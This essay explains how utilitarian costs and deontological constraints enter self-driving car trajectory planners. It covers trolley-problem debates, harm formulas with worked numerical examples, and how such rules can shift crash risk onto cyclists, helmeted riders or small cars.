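# Utilitarian and Deontological Rules for Self-Driving Cars: Who Bears the Risk, What Can Be Computed, and What Happens When Rules Conflict

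## What it means to give a car ethical rules

In a self-driving car, software steers, accelerates and brakes. A human driver in an emergency acts largely on instinct, but the software runs calculations that its makers set up months or years earlier, so their design choices mostly determine how the car treats the people around it. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers have argued for more than a decade about which moral principles should guide those choices. In a top-down approach, someone chooses the principle first, and engineers then program the car to follow it.

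An ethical rule for a car might be "cause as little harm as possible" or "never pass a cyclist too closely." Either has to become something a computer can evaluate, and most of that work happens in the planner, the software that generates possible paths for the car, compares them and selects one.

### One planning cycle

Suppose a car is about to drive between a cyclist on its right and a truck on its left. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) uses this example to show how ordinary driving shifts danger from one person to another.

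The cycle begins with sensors. Their measurements are noisy, their range is limited, and other objects block parts of their view. Perception software uses the measurements to list the type and position of each road user and to estimate where the car itself is. Any of these estimates can be wrong. Prediction software then estimates where each road user may go over the next few seconds. Nobody can know whether a cyclist will swerve around a pothole, so the software produces a range of possible paths, some more likely than others. A careful system also allows for people it cannot detect, such as a pedestrian behind a truck.

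Next the planner generates trajectories, which are planned paths with a speed at each moment, usually covering the next few seconds. The car could follow infinitely many, so the planner considers only a sample, with some slightly further left or right and some slower or faster. For each candidate, it estimates how likely the car is to hit each person and how much harm the collision would do (putting harm into a formula is a separate problem). The probability multiplied by the harm is the risk to that person. The planner scores every candidate and selects the best. The car starts to follow it, and the cycle repeats a moment later when new sensor readings arrive. As Roff (2018) emphasises in *The folly of trolleys*, a car therefore makes a long series of linked decisions on incomplete information, rather than one grand decision.

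When a self-driving car passes between a cyclist and a truck, every position it can take in the lane divides risk between its passengers and the cyclist, even if no one is about to die. Moving toward the truck puts more of the risk on the passengers, because the occupants of the lighter vehicle are more likely to be hurt in a collision. The cyclist bears more of it if the car moves the other way. The literature calls cyclists, pedestrians and motorcyclists "vulnerable road users" because they have no vehicle body around them.

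Human drivers make the same split without thinking about it, but one driver's habits hardly affect the total number of injuries and deaths. *Never Mind the Trolley* (Himmelreich, 2018) points out that a programmed habit is a general policy. Every car with the same software approaches every pedestrian crossing the same way, so small differences in braking add up to a sizeable number of injuries and deaths.

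### Two kinds of rule and two ways to build them in

A utilitarian rule selects the action with the best total expected outcome, which on the road usually means the least expected harm. When the car is between the cyclist and the truck, a utilitarian planner adds up the risks to the cyclist, the truck driver and the car's passengers, and chooses the position in the lane where the sum is lowest.

A deontological rule requires or forbids a kind of action, even when breaking the rule would give a better outcome. One example is "Never pass a cyclist with less than 1.5 metres to spare." If the road is too narrow for that, the car stays behind the cyclist, even if a driver close behind is so inattentive that squeezing past would be safer overall.

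In the planner, a duty becomes a constraint and an outcome becomes a cost. A constraint is a condition that a trajectory must meet to be allowed at all, and a cost function is a formula that gives each trajectory a number, the lowest being preferred. The planner throws out every trajectory that comes within 1.5 metres of the cyclist, calculates the cost of those that remain, and takes the cheapest. The order matters. No saving elsewhere can bring back a trajectory that broke the constraint, whereas one cost can always outweigh another. An engineer who replaces the constraint with a very large penalty for close passing has therefore changed the rule. The car will usually behave identically, but closeness now has a price, and in some situation the planner will pay it. (The mathematics of constraints is more involved than this.)

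Engineers can give a car either kind of rule top-down or bottom-up. These terms come from machine ethics, where *Artificial morality* (Allen, Smit and Wallach, 2005) compared top-down, bottom-up and hybrid designs. An engineer who writes a 1.5-metre gap for overtaking cyclists into the planner is working top-down. In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns acceptable behaviour from examples, feedback or experience. It might study thousands of recordings of people overtaking cyclists and reproduce the gap they leave. Nobody writes that distance into the system, and it may be impossible to find there afterwards. The machine can also pick up human faults from the recordings. Himmelreich cites studies in which drivers' willingness to yield to pedestrians varied with the pedestrian's age and race. Many designs combine the two approaches.

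### The trolley problem

Much of the public discussion of ethical cars starts from a thought experiment in Foot's (1967) *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*. The driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot assumed that the driver should steer toward the one man. She compared him with a judge who can stop a mob from killing five hostages only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. This would also sacrifice one life to save five, but most people are appalled by the idea. Foot argued that the driver has two conflicting duties not to injure, which she called negative duties, and should do the least injury he can because he cannot keep both. The judge, however, would have to injure one person to aid five others,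 and she held that the duty to give aid is weaker than the duty not to injure.

In *The Trolley Problem*, Thomson (1985) describes a variant that this explanation does not cover. The trolley's driver has fainted, and a passer-by is standing next to a switch. If she does nothing, she lets five people die, but if she throws the switch, she kills one. Thomson thinks she may throw it, which would be wrong if killing one were always worse than letting five die. A surgeon, however, may not cut up a healthy patient to save five others with his organs. Perhaps the surgeon wrongs his victim by using him merely as a means. Thomson remarks that it is far from obvious what using someone merely as a means consists in, so a rule against it may be hard to program.

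In the driving version, a person suddenly appears in front of a car at the mouth of a tunnel. The car either runs the person over or swerves into the wall and kills its passenger.

### Do trolley cases help?

Keeling (2019), in *Why Trolley Problems Matter for the Ethics of Automated Vehicles*, replies to four arguments that trolley cases are of little use in the ethics of self-driving cars. He defines a trolley case as a choice between two actions with known consequences, where each action distributes benefits and burdens among at least two parties and neither satisfies the interests of all parties.

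One objection to trolley cases is that they will not happen. Himmelreich argues more carefully that they require both an unavoidable crash and a car with enough control to choose its victim, and that these seldom occur together. At low speed the car has time to choose, but hitting a wall would probably only injure the passenger. At a speed that would certainly kill the passenger, the car has little control. Keeling accepts this point for the sake of argument but denies that it matters. He compares trolley cases to the Ideal Gas Law, which describes how real gases behave in a broad range of conditions even though no real gas is ideal. He argues that a simplified moral case can likewise isolate a property that makes an action right or wrong.

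Keeling's own example is a motorcyclist skidding toward a crowd on the pavement. A car could brake and let the motorcycle kill the pedestrians, or accelerate into the motorcyclist, killing him and saving them. A rule that counts only harm requires the car to accelerate. Keeling thinks the car is permitted to brake. If that intuition is sound, something besides the amount of harm must matter, perhaps the difference between doing harm and allowing it. Himmelreich doubts that people's intuitions are good evidence about situations so unfamiliar.

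The philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids object that real crashes involve risk where trolley cases involve certainty, and that reasoning about the two differs in kind. Keeling calls this the Moral Difference Argument and answers it with the standard model of decisions under risk. List the ways the world might be, $\omega_1, \ldots, \omega_n$. Each action leads to some outcome $x_i$ in each of them. Let $cr(\omega_i)$ be the car's degree of belief that $\omega_i$ is the actual world, and $u(x_i)$ the moral value of the outcome. The best-known decision rule is to choose the action with the highest value of

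$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} cr(\omega_i)\,u(x_i)$$

An example with invented numbers shows how the formula works. A pedestrian at the kerb will step out with probability 0.02. Driving on has a value of −100 if she steps out and 0 if she does not. Braking has a value of −5 if she steps out and −1 if she does not, since hard braking has drawbacks too. The expected value is −2 for driving on and −1.08 for braking, so the car brakes. If the probability is only 0.005, the expected values are −0.5 and −1.02, so the car drives on. The probabilities come from sensors and prediction, but values such as −100 and −1 have to come from somewhere else. Keeling claims that trolley cases help to settle what those values should be.

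This approach works well for a utilitarian. Keeling allows the values to reflect whether the car killed someone or let someone die, but that makes a prohibition one more weight in the sum. Someone who thinks killing is absolutely prohibited must instead decide how small a probability of killing is acceptable, because hardly any trajectory reduces it to zero. Cases whose outcomes are certain cannot provide that threshold. Himmelreich similarly says it is unclear whether principles for such cases extend to uncertain ones.

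Himmelreich observed that trolley cases presuppose top-down design, since they picture an agent deriving an explicit decision from a principle. Much of artificial intelligence now relies instead on neural networks, which learn from data. Keeling calls this objection the Impossible Deliberation Argument and concedes that it is decisive against what he calls collision optimisation algorithms, which take a trolley case as input and return the permitted actions. The philosopher Derek Leben proposed one that compares everyone's chance of survival under each action and picks the action whose worst-off person has the best chance. But a real car may not even know how many people are involved, let alone their chances. Keeling defends a more modest use of trolley cases. Utilitarians have long separated a criterion of rightness, which explains why an action is right, from a decision procedure, which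 is a method for choosing. Someone can believe that good consequences make actions right and still advise people not to calculate them. Similarly, philosophers can work out what matters in a collision and leave engineers to find a design that respects it.

Keeling probably concedes too much. He takes a top-down system to be one whose rules fit into first-order logic, the formal language of "all", "some", "and" and "not". Two years later, Geisslinger and colleagues proposed an explicit cost function for a trajectory planner that takes uncertain collision probabilities as its input, and they describe the approach as top-down. Learned software can perceive and predict while a written formula compares the trajectories. Their framework was a proposal on paper, but it shows that a top-down rule need not assume certainty, the assumption that defeats Leben's rule.

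The last of the four, the Wrong Question Argument, is political. Himmelreich thinks that because people disagree deeply about moral principles, a car's settings should be a social compromise rather than the correct answer to a dilemma. Keeling agrees that a rule needs broad acceptance but says this isn't enough, since a society could agree on an immoral rule. He adds that laws against theft and murder are widely accepted even though they rest partly on moral arguments.

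### Risk management instead of dilemmas

In *Vehicle Automation and the Duty to Act*, Goodall (2014) starts from the fact that driving always carries some risk. Software will probably assess that risk as it changes and set how much is allowable for the car and for everyone nearby. It may sometimes have to expose the car's passengers to a small risk to spare other people an equal or greater one, which raises a moral question even when no one is certain to die. According to Himmelreich, Goodall later objected that trolley cases offer two options where a car has more, assume certainty about both the surroundings and the outcomes, and rarely occur. Goodall instead recommends risk management, which means estimating how likely and how bad each possible outcome is, then deciding openly how to balance the risks. Geisslinger and colleagues see a practical advantage in such explicit calculations, because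 investigators can review them after an accident to learn why the car did what it did.

A fourteen-member expert group of the European Commission took a similar view in 2020. Its report, *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, treats dilemmas as a limit case of continuous risk management and notes that it may be hard to pinpoint when risk management turns into a dilemma. The group considers a car's behaviour in a dilemma acceptable by default if the car complied with the major ethical and legal principles during the whole sequence that led to the crash, and if no reasonable earlier action would have prevented the dilemma. It does not prescribe whom the car should hit. Under one of the principles, makers may calibrate cars to reduce strong inequalities in harm, for instance by giving cyclists more room, provided that total harm to other road users does not rise. The group cautions that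 its principles "cannot be applied with a mechanical top-down procedure" and need public discussion in context.

Risk management suits the planner better than trolley cases do, because a planner scores trajectories in every cycle without separating ethical decisions from ordinary driving decisions. But Keeling's question still applies, since someone has to decide how bad a broken leg is compared with a death, and whether a passenger's risk counts as much as a pedestrian's.

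Whoever writes the rule faces three problems. First, a sum of risks doesn't show who bears them, so a rule that minimises the sum can give the same people the larger share on every trip. Second, duties are hard to state exactly and can conflict. Himmelreich notes that a person understands "slow down" at once, while a programmer has to specify by how much, given the car behind, the neighbourhood and the time of day. If a planner has several strict constraints, there may be no trajectory that meets them all. Third, computation is limited. Roff warns that planning with incomplete information can become intractable, meaning that every known exact method becomes impractically slow as the problem grows. Engineers then simplify or approximate, and can no longer guarantee that the car takes the best trajectory under its rule.

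## Turning "minimise harm" into a calculation

To minimise harm, a planner needs a number for the harm that each trajectory might do. *Autonomous Driving Ethics* outlined how to get one, and a year later Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, turned the outline into working software. Risk is again probability multiplied by harm, which for road user $i$ on trajectory $u$ gives

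$$R_i(u) = p_i(u)\,H_i(u)$$

The collision probability $p_i$ and the harm $H_i$ both run from 0 to 1. Multiplying them to get the risk $R_i$ is simple. Nearly all the moral choices are in deciding what $H$ includes, whose $R$ counts toward the utilitarian total, and how the planner combines the $R$ values.

### Which harms count

Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp count only injuries to people, not property damage, because they think personal injury must take priority in any case. They also ignore age, gender and quality of life, as the law in many countries would require anyway. They decline to say whether a lifelong disabling injury could be worse than death.

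Harm without a crash is also left out. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the expected severity of some event. That event could in principle be a breach of traffic rules, but this paper too calculates only the risk of collisions. If a cyclist gives up cycling after too many close passes, neither group's total includes that harm.

Delay has to count for something, though. A rule that minimised injuries and nothing else would keep the car parked, since any movement carries some risk. (Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.) So the planner's full cost function adds terms for mobility and comfort to the term for risk:

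$$J_{\text{total}} = J_{\text{risk}} + J_{\text{mobility}} + J_{\text{comfort}}$$

The relative size of these terms determines how far the car will increase danger to arrive sooner. In practice, "minimise harm" means reducing harm only where the reduction justifies the added travel time, and someone has to decide how much time a given reduction is worth.

### From a crash to a harm value

A car cannot know whether the cyclist beside it has brittle bones. It can estimate masses, speeds, the angle of a collision and the part of a vehicle that would take the impact, and Geisslinger and colleagues build their harm value from these. They begin with the change of speed that a crash would force on each party. This depends on the speed $w$ at which the two parties, A and B, approach each other, which follows from their own speeds $v$ and the angle $\alpha$ between their directions of travel:

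$$w^2 = v_A^2 - 2\cos(\alpha)\,v_A v_B + v_B^2$$

The masses $m$ then determine how much of $w$ each party has to absorb. For A, the change of speed is

$$\Delta v_A = w \cdot \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}$$

The fraction follows from conservation of momentum if both parties move together after the impact, and the lighter party undergoes the larger change in velocity.

Suppose a 1,500 kg car travelling at 50 km/h hits a cyclist from behind. The cyclist is riding at 20 km/h and weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The closing speed is 30 km/h, so the cyclist's speed changes by $1500/1590 \times 30$, or about 28 km/h, and the car's by less than 2 km/h. If two equally heavy cars meet head-on at 50 km/h each, the closing speed is 100 km/h and each car's speed changes by 50 km/h.

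A logistic curve, which is S-shaped and stays between 0 and 1, then converts the change of speed into harm:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1\Delta v - c_{\text{area}}}}$$

Here $c_1$ sets how steeply harm rises with the change of speed, $c_0$ sets where the rise begins, and $c_{\text{area}}$ shifts the curve according to where the impact lands. The group estimated them from the Crash Report Sampling System, a database of US crashes, fitting one curve for people inside vehicles and another for pedestrians, cyclists and others without protection. Crashes on the driver's side look worse in the raw data because every moving car has a driver but many have no front passenger. A planner using those figures would have rated the passenger's side the better one to hit, so the group made the impact areas symmetrical to reduce this bias.

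The curve gives the probability that the crash causes a MAIS3+ injury. Doctors use the Abbreviated Injury Scale to grade each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable), and MAIS is the grade of a person's worst injury. MAIS3+ means a serious injury or worse, including most deaths.

This makes $H$ the probability of crossing a threshold rather than an amount of harm. If two crashes each have a 40% chance of causing a serious injury, both score 0.4, even if the likely injury is a broken thigh in one and death in the other. Geisslinger and colleagues wanted to avoid ranking death against lifelong injury. But a planner has to act on some ranking, and theirs treats death, lifelong injury and a serious injury that heals within months as equal. Minor injuries have no value of their own.

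*EPSM* (2025), which proposes a measure of how dangerous a car's perception errors are, instead ranks death above serious injury by giving death its own band. A collision between vehicles scores between 0.8 and 1 if it is more likely than not to kill someone, and between 0.2 and 0.8 if it is more likely than not to cause a MAIS3+ injury but not death. Below that is a band for MAIS2+ injuries. The cutoff for death is sharp, so a crash with a 49% chance of killing someone still scores below 0.8.

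The choice of database matters too. *Benefit evaluation of V2X-enhanced braking in view obstructed crossing use cases* (2025), a study of cars that receive radio warnings about hidden traffic, fits logistic curves to the German crash database GIDAS. These curves give the probability of severe or fatal injury directly from impact speed, without an intermediate calculation using masses. The cyclists' curve is higher than the car occupants' curve at every speed and rises more steeply. Both studies therefore find cyclists more vulnerable, but the German and American data define a bad injury differently, so the difference in risk between a cyclist and a driver may not be the same in both.

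A planner can also estimate severity without injury data. Tolksdorf and colleagues do this in their example implementation by calculating severity from kinetic energy, with separate functions for different pairs of colliding parts, such as one car's front and another's side. Kinetic energy grows with the square of speed and has no upper limit, whereas an injury probability curve levels off near 1. At speeds where a serious injury is already almost certain, braking a little barely changes a MAIS3+ score, although it might save the person's life. It would still clearly lower an energy score. But energy is a poor measure of harm to people, since the same impact injures a cyclist far more than a driver with a seat belt and an airbag.

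### The probability

Geisslinger and colleagues regard collision probability as mainly a technical matter and harm as the part that raises ethical questions. Their planner uses a neural network to predict each road user's most likely position at each moment, with a bell-shaped spread of other possible positions around it. It then calculates the collision probability from how much of that spread overlaps with the car's planned position. This calculation includes only uncertainty about where road users will go, not errors in detecting them or in controlling the car.

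Technical choices still have moral effects. Li and Okhrin (2025), in *Learning to Drive Ethically*, reuse the harm formula above in a planner that learns by trial and error. To save computing time, the planner first checks whether the outlines of the car and the other road user overlap at their expected positions, and sets the collision probability to zero if they don't. It therefore assigns no risk to passing a cyclist with a hand's breadth to spare, if the cyclist is expected to ride straight on. The method of Tolksdorf and colleagues accounts for uncertainty about positions, so it usually gives such a near miss a risk above zero, which is the main reason for using risk at all.

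They also replace the single product with a weighted sum over all the ways a collision could happen. In their notation this is an integral,

$$R = \int_{\text{collisions}} s(\mathbf{z})\,p(\mathbf{z})\,d\mathbf{z}$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ describes the positions, headings and speeds, $p(\mathbf{z})$ is how likely they are, and $s(\mathbf{z})$ is the severity of the crash that results. Suppose the car might clip a cyclist with probability 0.0015 and harm 0.4, or hit the cyclist squarely with probability 0.0005 and harm 0.8. The risk is 0.0006 + 0.0004 = 0.001. A planner using the simpler product would reach the same figure with a probability of 0.002 and an average harm of 0.5.

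Risk also changes from moment to moment along a trajectory. Geisslinger and colleagues keep only the highest value:

$$R(u) = \max_t\; p(u,t)\,H(u,t)$$

The calculation counts only the worst moment because the chance of hitting a cyclist after 1.0 seconds and the chance after 1.1 seconds largely describe the same crash, and adding them would count it twice. The drawback is that a car that stays beside the cyclist for two seconds scores no worse than one that passes in half a second, if their worst moments are equally bad.

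### Overtaking a cyclist

Suppose a car is about to overtake a cyclist while another car approaches in the opposite lane. The first car can stay in its lane and pass close to the cyclist, or move over the centre line. Each car has one person in it. The numbers are invented. Each entry is a collision probability multiplied by a harm value.

| | Passing close | Moving over the centre line |
|---|---|---|
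| Cyclist | 0.002 × 0.5 = 0.001 | 0.0004 × 0.5 = 0.0002 |
| Car's occupant | 0.002 × 0.01 = 0.00002 | 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003 |
| Oncoming driver | 0 | 0.001 × 0.3 = 0.0003 |
| **Total** | **0.00102** | **0.0008** |

(The right-hand column ignores the occupant's tiny risk from hitting the cyclist.) The total is lower on the right, so the car moves over.

If the cyclist's harm value is lowered from 0.5 to 0.35 and everything else stays the same, passing close comes to 0.0007 + 0.00002 = 0.00072 and moving over comes to 0.00014 + 0.0006 = 0.00074, so the car passes close. Its decision has changed even though the road situation and the principle of minimising harm have not. The switch happens at a harm value of 0.3625, where the totals are equal.

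The choice depends on the ratio of the cyclist's harm value to those of people in cars, so multiplying every value by the same factor would not change the choice. That ratio depends on the injury threshold, the crash database and the shape of the curves. An engineer who picks MAIS3+ because the data are good may therefore be deciding, probably without noticing, how closely cars pass cyclists.

The choice is just as sensitive to the probabilities. With the original harm values, raising the chance of a head-on collision from 0.001 to 0.0014 brings the total for moving over to 0.00104, and the car again passes close. A prediction network would have to be accurate to within a few ten-thousandths to identify the less harmful option reliably.

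The car could also wait behind the cyclist. If waiting carries a total risk of 0.00005, it is less risky than either way of overtaking, and a rule based only on harm would always make the car wait. The car overtakes only if the mobility term adds a penalty of more than 0.00075 for the delay, in the same units as the injuries.

### Whose risk to include

In the example, a planner that protected only its own occupant would compare 0.00002 with 0.0003 and pass close to the cyclist. This is typical, because hitting a cyclist barely changes a car's speed. In the earlier rear-end collision the change was less than 2 km/h, so the car's occupant was at almost no risk, and such a planner would do little to keep its distance from the cyclist. Li and Okhrin call this the selfish mode and train a version of their planner on it for comparison. Their other version counts the risk to everyone, with no extra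 weight for vulnerable road users.

In Geisslinger and colleagues' formula, "everyone" means each road user the car has detected, and a road user is a cyclist, a pedestrian or a whole vehicle. A car carrying a family of five therefore counts once, the same as a car with only a driver. Sensors often cannot tell how many people are in a vehicle, so counting them would be difficult, but a utilitarian would presumably want to try.

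Estimates of risk also depend on whose information is used. In *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026) describe a self-driving car that overtakes through another driver's blind spot and then cuts in. The car has tracked the other vehicle throughout, so the manoeuvre may be safe by its own estimate, but the other driver has not seen it coming. Tolksdorf and colleagues argue that a planner should estimate each person's risk from the information available to that person, and that the planner of Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp uses only the car's information. They add that this planner ignores differences in how severely a crash would harm each party. That seems mistaken, because its formula gives the lighter party a larger change of speed and uses a separate curve for unprotected people.

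To test how much the choice matters, they ran a planner in 683 simulated scenarios: 547 at a T-junction, 71 at a merging point and 65 from recordings of traffic on an American highway. The planner minimised the car's deviation from a set route and speed, together with a risk cost that adds up risk over the next two seconds. One version counted only the risk to the car, another only the risk to other road users, and a third the average of the two costs. The two versions that counted other road users ran three times each, with those road users having low, moderate or high uncertainty about what the car would do.

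In one T-junction scenario, the planner that counted only the car's own risk turned left before an approaching vehicle reached the junction. The other two planners stopped and let the vehicle pass. Overall, counting other road users' risk as well as the car's own raised the car's risk cost by 7.5 to 8.7% and cut that of every other road user by 8.4 to 22.3%, depending on the level of uncertainty. This barely slowed the car at the T-junction, where it covered about 52 metres on average in either case.

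The planner that counted only other people's risk did worst in total. It put the car in considerably more danger than the planner that also counted the car's own risk, without making others consistently much safer. The most self-sacrificing rule is therefore not necessarily the kindest, because a rule that gives the occupants' risk no weight allows a large increase in that risk in exchange for a trivial reduction in someone else's.

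These results need some discounting. The measure of total risk was the same average that the third planner was built to minimise, so it is no great surprise that this planner scored well on it. The exchange rate between the car's risk and other people's is more informative, but it depends on several simplifications:

- Other road users did not react to the car. A real driver might brake for a car turning across the junction, which could make the self-interested planner less dangerous than it appears, or might swerve and make things worse.
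- The researchers set other people's uncertainty about the car by hand, because models that predict it are still at an early stage. And since nobody reacted, a confused driver in the simulation drove exactly like a well-informed one. The uncertainty raised the calculated risk without being able to cause a crash.
- Severity came from kinetic energy. The researchers also had to adjust how speed entered the comparison, so the difference between perspectives came mostly from uncertainty about position and heading. They expect a better severity model to show larger differences.
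- The planner ignored collisions between other road users, such as a driver who avoids the car and hits a cyclist instead.

The simulations therefore suggest that a car drives differently depending on whose risk its planner counts, and that counting other people can reduce their calculated risk while leaving the occupants only slightly worse off. They don't show how many injuries such a planner would prevent.

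### Adding, averaging or counting crashes

The example simply added the three risks. Geisslinger and colleagues divide the sum by the number of road users, $n$:

$$J_B(u) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i(u)$$

They call this the Bayes principle, the utilitarian part of a risk term that also includes fairness terms. Dividing by the number of people doesn't change which trajectory has the lowest risk, as long as every trajectory involves the same people. In the example, the averages are 0.00034 and 0.00027, so the car still moves over.

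Dividing by the number of road users matters once the planner weighs risk against delay. Suppose a cyclist faces a risk of 0.001 and the only other road user, the car, has an occupant who faces none. The average risk is 0.0005. If the car then detects eight more vehicles, none of them at risk, the average falls to 0.0001, while the penalty for delay stays the same. The cyclist is in as much danger as before, but reducing that danger now counts for only a fifth as much against the delay.

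Geisslinger and colleagues average the risks so that the risk term stays in the same range on empty and crowded roads. With a plain sum, dozens of negligible risks could add up and make the car drive hesitantly in heavy traffic. A utilitarian should probably accept that hesitancy, since more people in danger is worse than fewer. Averaging makes the planner easier to tune, but it also makes the weight of one person's injury depend on how many bystanders the sensors detect.

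A third method counts harmful events instead of injured people. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) sets its limit on acceptable risk in terms of events in which at least one person suffers an injury of a given severity. If a crash would injure the people in two vehicles with probabilities $h_1$ and $h_2$, independently of each other, the chance of at least one injury is

$$1 - (1 - h_1)(1 - h_2)$$

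For the head-on collision in the example, with harm values of 0.3 each, this method gives 0.51, while adding the values gives 0.6. If one injury is certain, a second does not change this method's result.

This is enough to change what the car does. When the cyclist's harm value is 0.35, minimising the sum of risks makes the car pass close. If we instead count events with at least one serious injury, passing close scores about 0.00071 and moving over about 0.00065, so the car moves over. It now exposes two people to a possible head-on crash, partly because the method counts serious injuries to both of them as one event.

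## Checking who ends up bearing the risk

Adding risks, averaging them and counting crashes all reduce a trajectory to a single number that doesn't show who is in danger. This hardly matters on one trip, because the risk from one close pass is tiny and the next pass may involve somebody else. But a programmed habit is a policy for a whole fleet, as Himmelreich pointed out, so a slight bias has the same effect each time a similar situation occurs. If those situations usually involve the same two groups, such as cyclists and car passengers, one group bears extra risk for as long as the software is in use.

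Liu (2018), in *Three Types of Structural Discrimination Introduced by Autonomous Vehicles*, contrasts this with human drivers, who react to emergencies separately and in different ways. Their reactions only partly cancel out, because drivers share prejudices about whom to yield to. Liu expects patterns in who bears the risk even among cars that share no code, because learning systems with similar goals and constraints tend to learn similar behaviour. Competition between manufacturers might therefore not spread that risk more evenly.

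### The helmet case

Suppose a car cannot avoid hitting one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. Goodall introduced this case in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). Under a rule that minimises harm, the car would hit the rider with the helmet, who is more likely to survive, and this choice is easy to defend for a single crash.

Suppose a fleet faces 1,000 such choices, and a helmeted rider has a 40% chance of dying if a car hits him, while an unhelmeted rider has a 60% chance. These figures are invented. If each choice is made by coin toss, cars will hit each kind of rider about 500 times.

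| Rule | Helmeted riders killed | Unhelmeted riders killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 200 | 300 | 500 |
| Least expected harm | 400 | 0 | 400 |
| Least expected harm, after all riders give up helmets | 0 | 600 | 600 |

Harm minimisation results in 100 fewer deaths than the coin toss, but everyone who dies under it was wearing a helmet. A helmeted rider's chance of dying in one of these situations rises from 20% to 40%, while an unhelmeted rider's falls from 30% to zero.

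Lin (2016), in *Why Ethics Matters for Autonomous Cars*, objects that the rule penalises riders for a responsible decision and may encourage some of them to stop wearing helmets. If they all stop, the total rises to 600, which is worse than the coin toss. It doesn't take all of them. If a fraction $q$ of the helmeted riders give up their helmets, the expected number of deaths is

$$400(1-q) + 600q = 400 + 200q$$

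and this passes 500 once more than half have done so.

In a forced choice, a rider would be safer without a helmet. The next table gives one rider's chance of death, assuming the car picks between the riders with equal probability when both are alike.

| | Other rider has a helmet | Other rider has none |
|---|---|---|
| **This rider has a helmet** | 20% | 40% |
| **This rider has none** | 0% | 30% |

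Each rider is better off without a helmet, whatever the other does. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because if neither wears a helmet, each faces a 30% chance of death, compared with 20% if both wear one.

Outside forced choices, however, the helmet still protects its wearer. Riding without it raises the chance of death by 20 percentage points in an ordinary crash and lowers it by 10 or 20 points in a forced choice. A rider who weighs these risks would therefore give up the helmet only if he expected at least as many forced choices as ordinary crashes. Nobody should expect that, so Lin's incentive is weak for such a rider.

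Riders may not do the sums, though, and a small response could cancel the benefit. Suppose the helmeted riders also have 10,000 ordinary crashes over the same period, with the same chances of death. Each 1% of them who give up helmets then adds 20 deaths in ordinary crashes and 2 in forced choices. If just under 5% do so, the extra deaths offset the 100 lives that the rule saved. The incentive objection depends on how people would react to news about the rule, which is hard to predict. The complaint about fairness doesn't depend on this, because the helmeted riders bear the burden even if nobody changes their behaviour.

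Lin also considers the opposite rule, which would hit the unhelmeted rider because he has been reckless, and points out that this too goes beyond minimising harm, since it considers what people deserve. In *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, Goodall (2016) takes the case to suggest either that the software should ignore helmets or that maximising safety is too simple a goal. Ignoring helmets amounts to the coin toss, which participants in Robohub's *Autonomous car poll* (2014) also preferred, and in the example it leads to 100 more deaths. A rule that protected the worst-off person in each crash, as Leben's does, would still hit the helmeted rider every time, because his chance of survival is 60% and the unhelmeted rider's is 40%.

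### Sturdy cars and fragile cars

The harm formula of Geisslinger and colleagues has no term for helmets, so a planner using it cannot favour people without helmets. The formula does include mass, so the planner can choose between a heavy vehicle and a light one without an extra sensor or a deliberate preference.

Suppose a self-driving car weighing 1,500 kg must hit either a 2,250 kg SUV or a 1,000 kg small car, at a closing speed of 50 km/h in both cases. The momentum formula gives these changes of speed:

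| | Self-driving car | Other vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Hits the SUV | 30 km/h | 20 km/h |
| Hits the small car | 20 km/h | 30 km/h |

A planner that counts only its own passengers hits the small car, while one that counts only other people hits the SUV. Lin draws the same conclusions, and adds that a car that could identify the models around it might favor hitting one known for safety, such as a Volvo. Owners of the targeted cars would then bear extra risk through no fault of their own, just because they cared about safety or needed room for a large family. This might reduce sales of safe cars.

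If each vehicle carries one person and the same injury curve applies to all of them, a planner that counts everyone equally assigns the same cost to hitting either vehicle. This tie depends on the masses I picked for the example and doesn't hold in general. At speeds where the injury curve is still steepening, the total injury risk is lowest when the car hits the vehicle closest to its own mass. A fleet of 2,000 kg robotaxis would therefore hit the SUVs, and a fleet of 1,200 kg ones would hit the small cars. Someone reading the cost function would not easily notice this.

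Goodall describes a milder version that needs no crash. Some vehicles do unusual damage to whatever they hit, so a planner might keep a longer gap behind them. Damage rises with mass, so self-driving cars would follow smaller and cheaper cars more closely and eventually run into them more often. If people on low incomes own most of those cars, the safety feature would shift crashes onto them. Goodall doesn't think this makes varying the gap wrong in itself, but he thinks the feature's makers owe a moral justification for it.

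Better injury estimates would lead a harm-minimising planner to shift risk onto more groups. Goodall cites figures showing that a 70-year-old is three times as likely to die in a given crash as a 20-year-old, a woman 28% more likely than a man, and a drunk passenger twice as likely as a sober one. A planner using these figures would steer toward people who are young, male or sober. Lin notes that the code of ethics of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, commits its members not to discriminate by age, gender or disability. Geisslinger and colleagues leave such traits out of their formula. This makes their planner fairer in this respect but less accurate, and a utilitarian would object that more people die as a result.

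### The statistical trolley problem

Forced choices between two victims are rare, but lane position affects risk on every trip. *The Trolley, the Bull Bar, and Why Engineers Should Care* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2019) turns the trolley problem into a statistical one. In Geisslinger and colleagues' summary, a car's behaviour implicitly determines who faces the greater risk of becoming a victim, rather than who is sacrificed for whom, and this risk leads to deaths over enough trips by enough cars.

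Suppose a fleet's cars pass between a cyclist and a truck, as in the earlier example, a billion times a year. The figures are invented.

| Lane position | Cyclists killed per year | Car occupants killed per year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centred | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Slightly closer to the cyclist | 23 | 6 | 29 |

With the second position, one fewer person dies each year overall, but three more cyclists die. A cyclist's risk per pass rises from 20 to 23 in a billion, a change nobody on the road could notice. An investigator examining any one of the 23 deaths would find that the car had followed a reasonable path.

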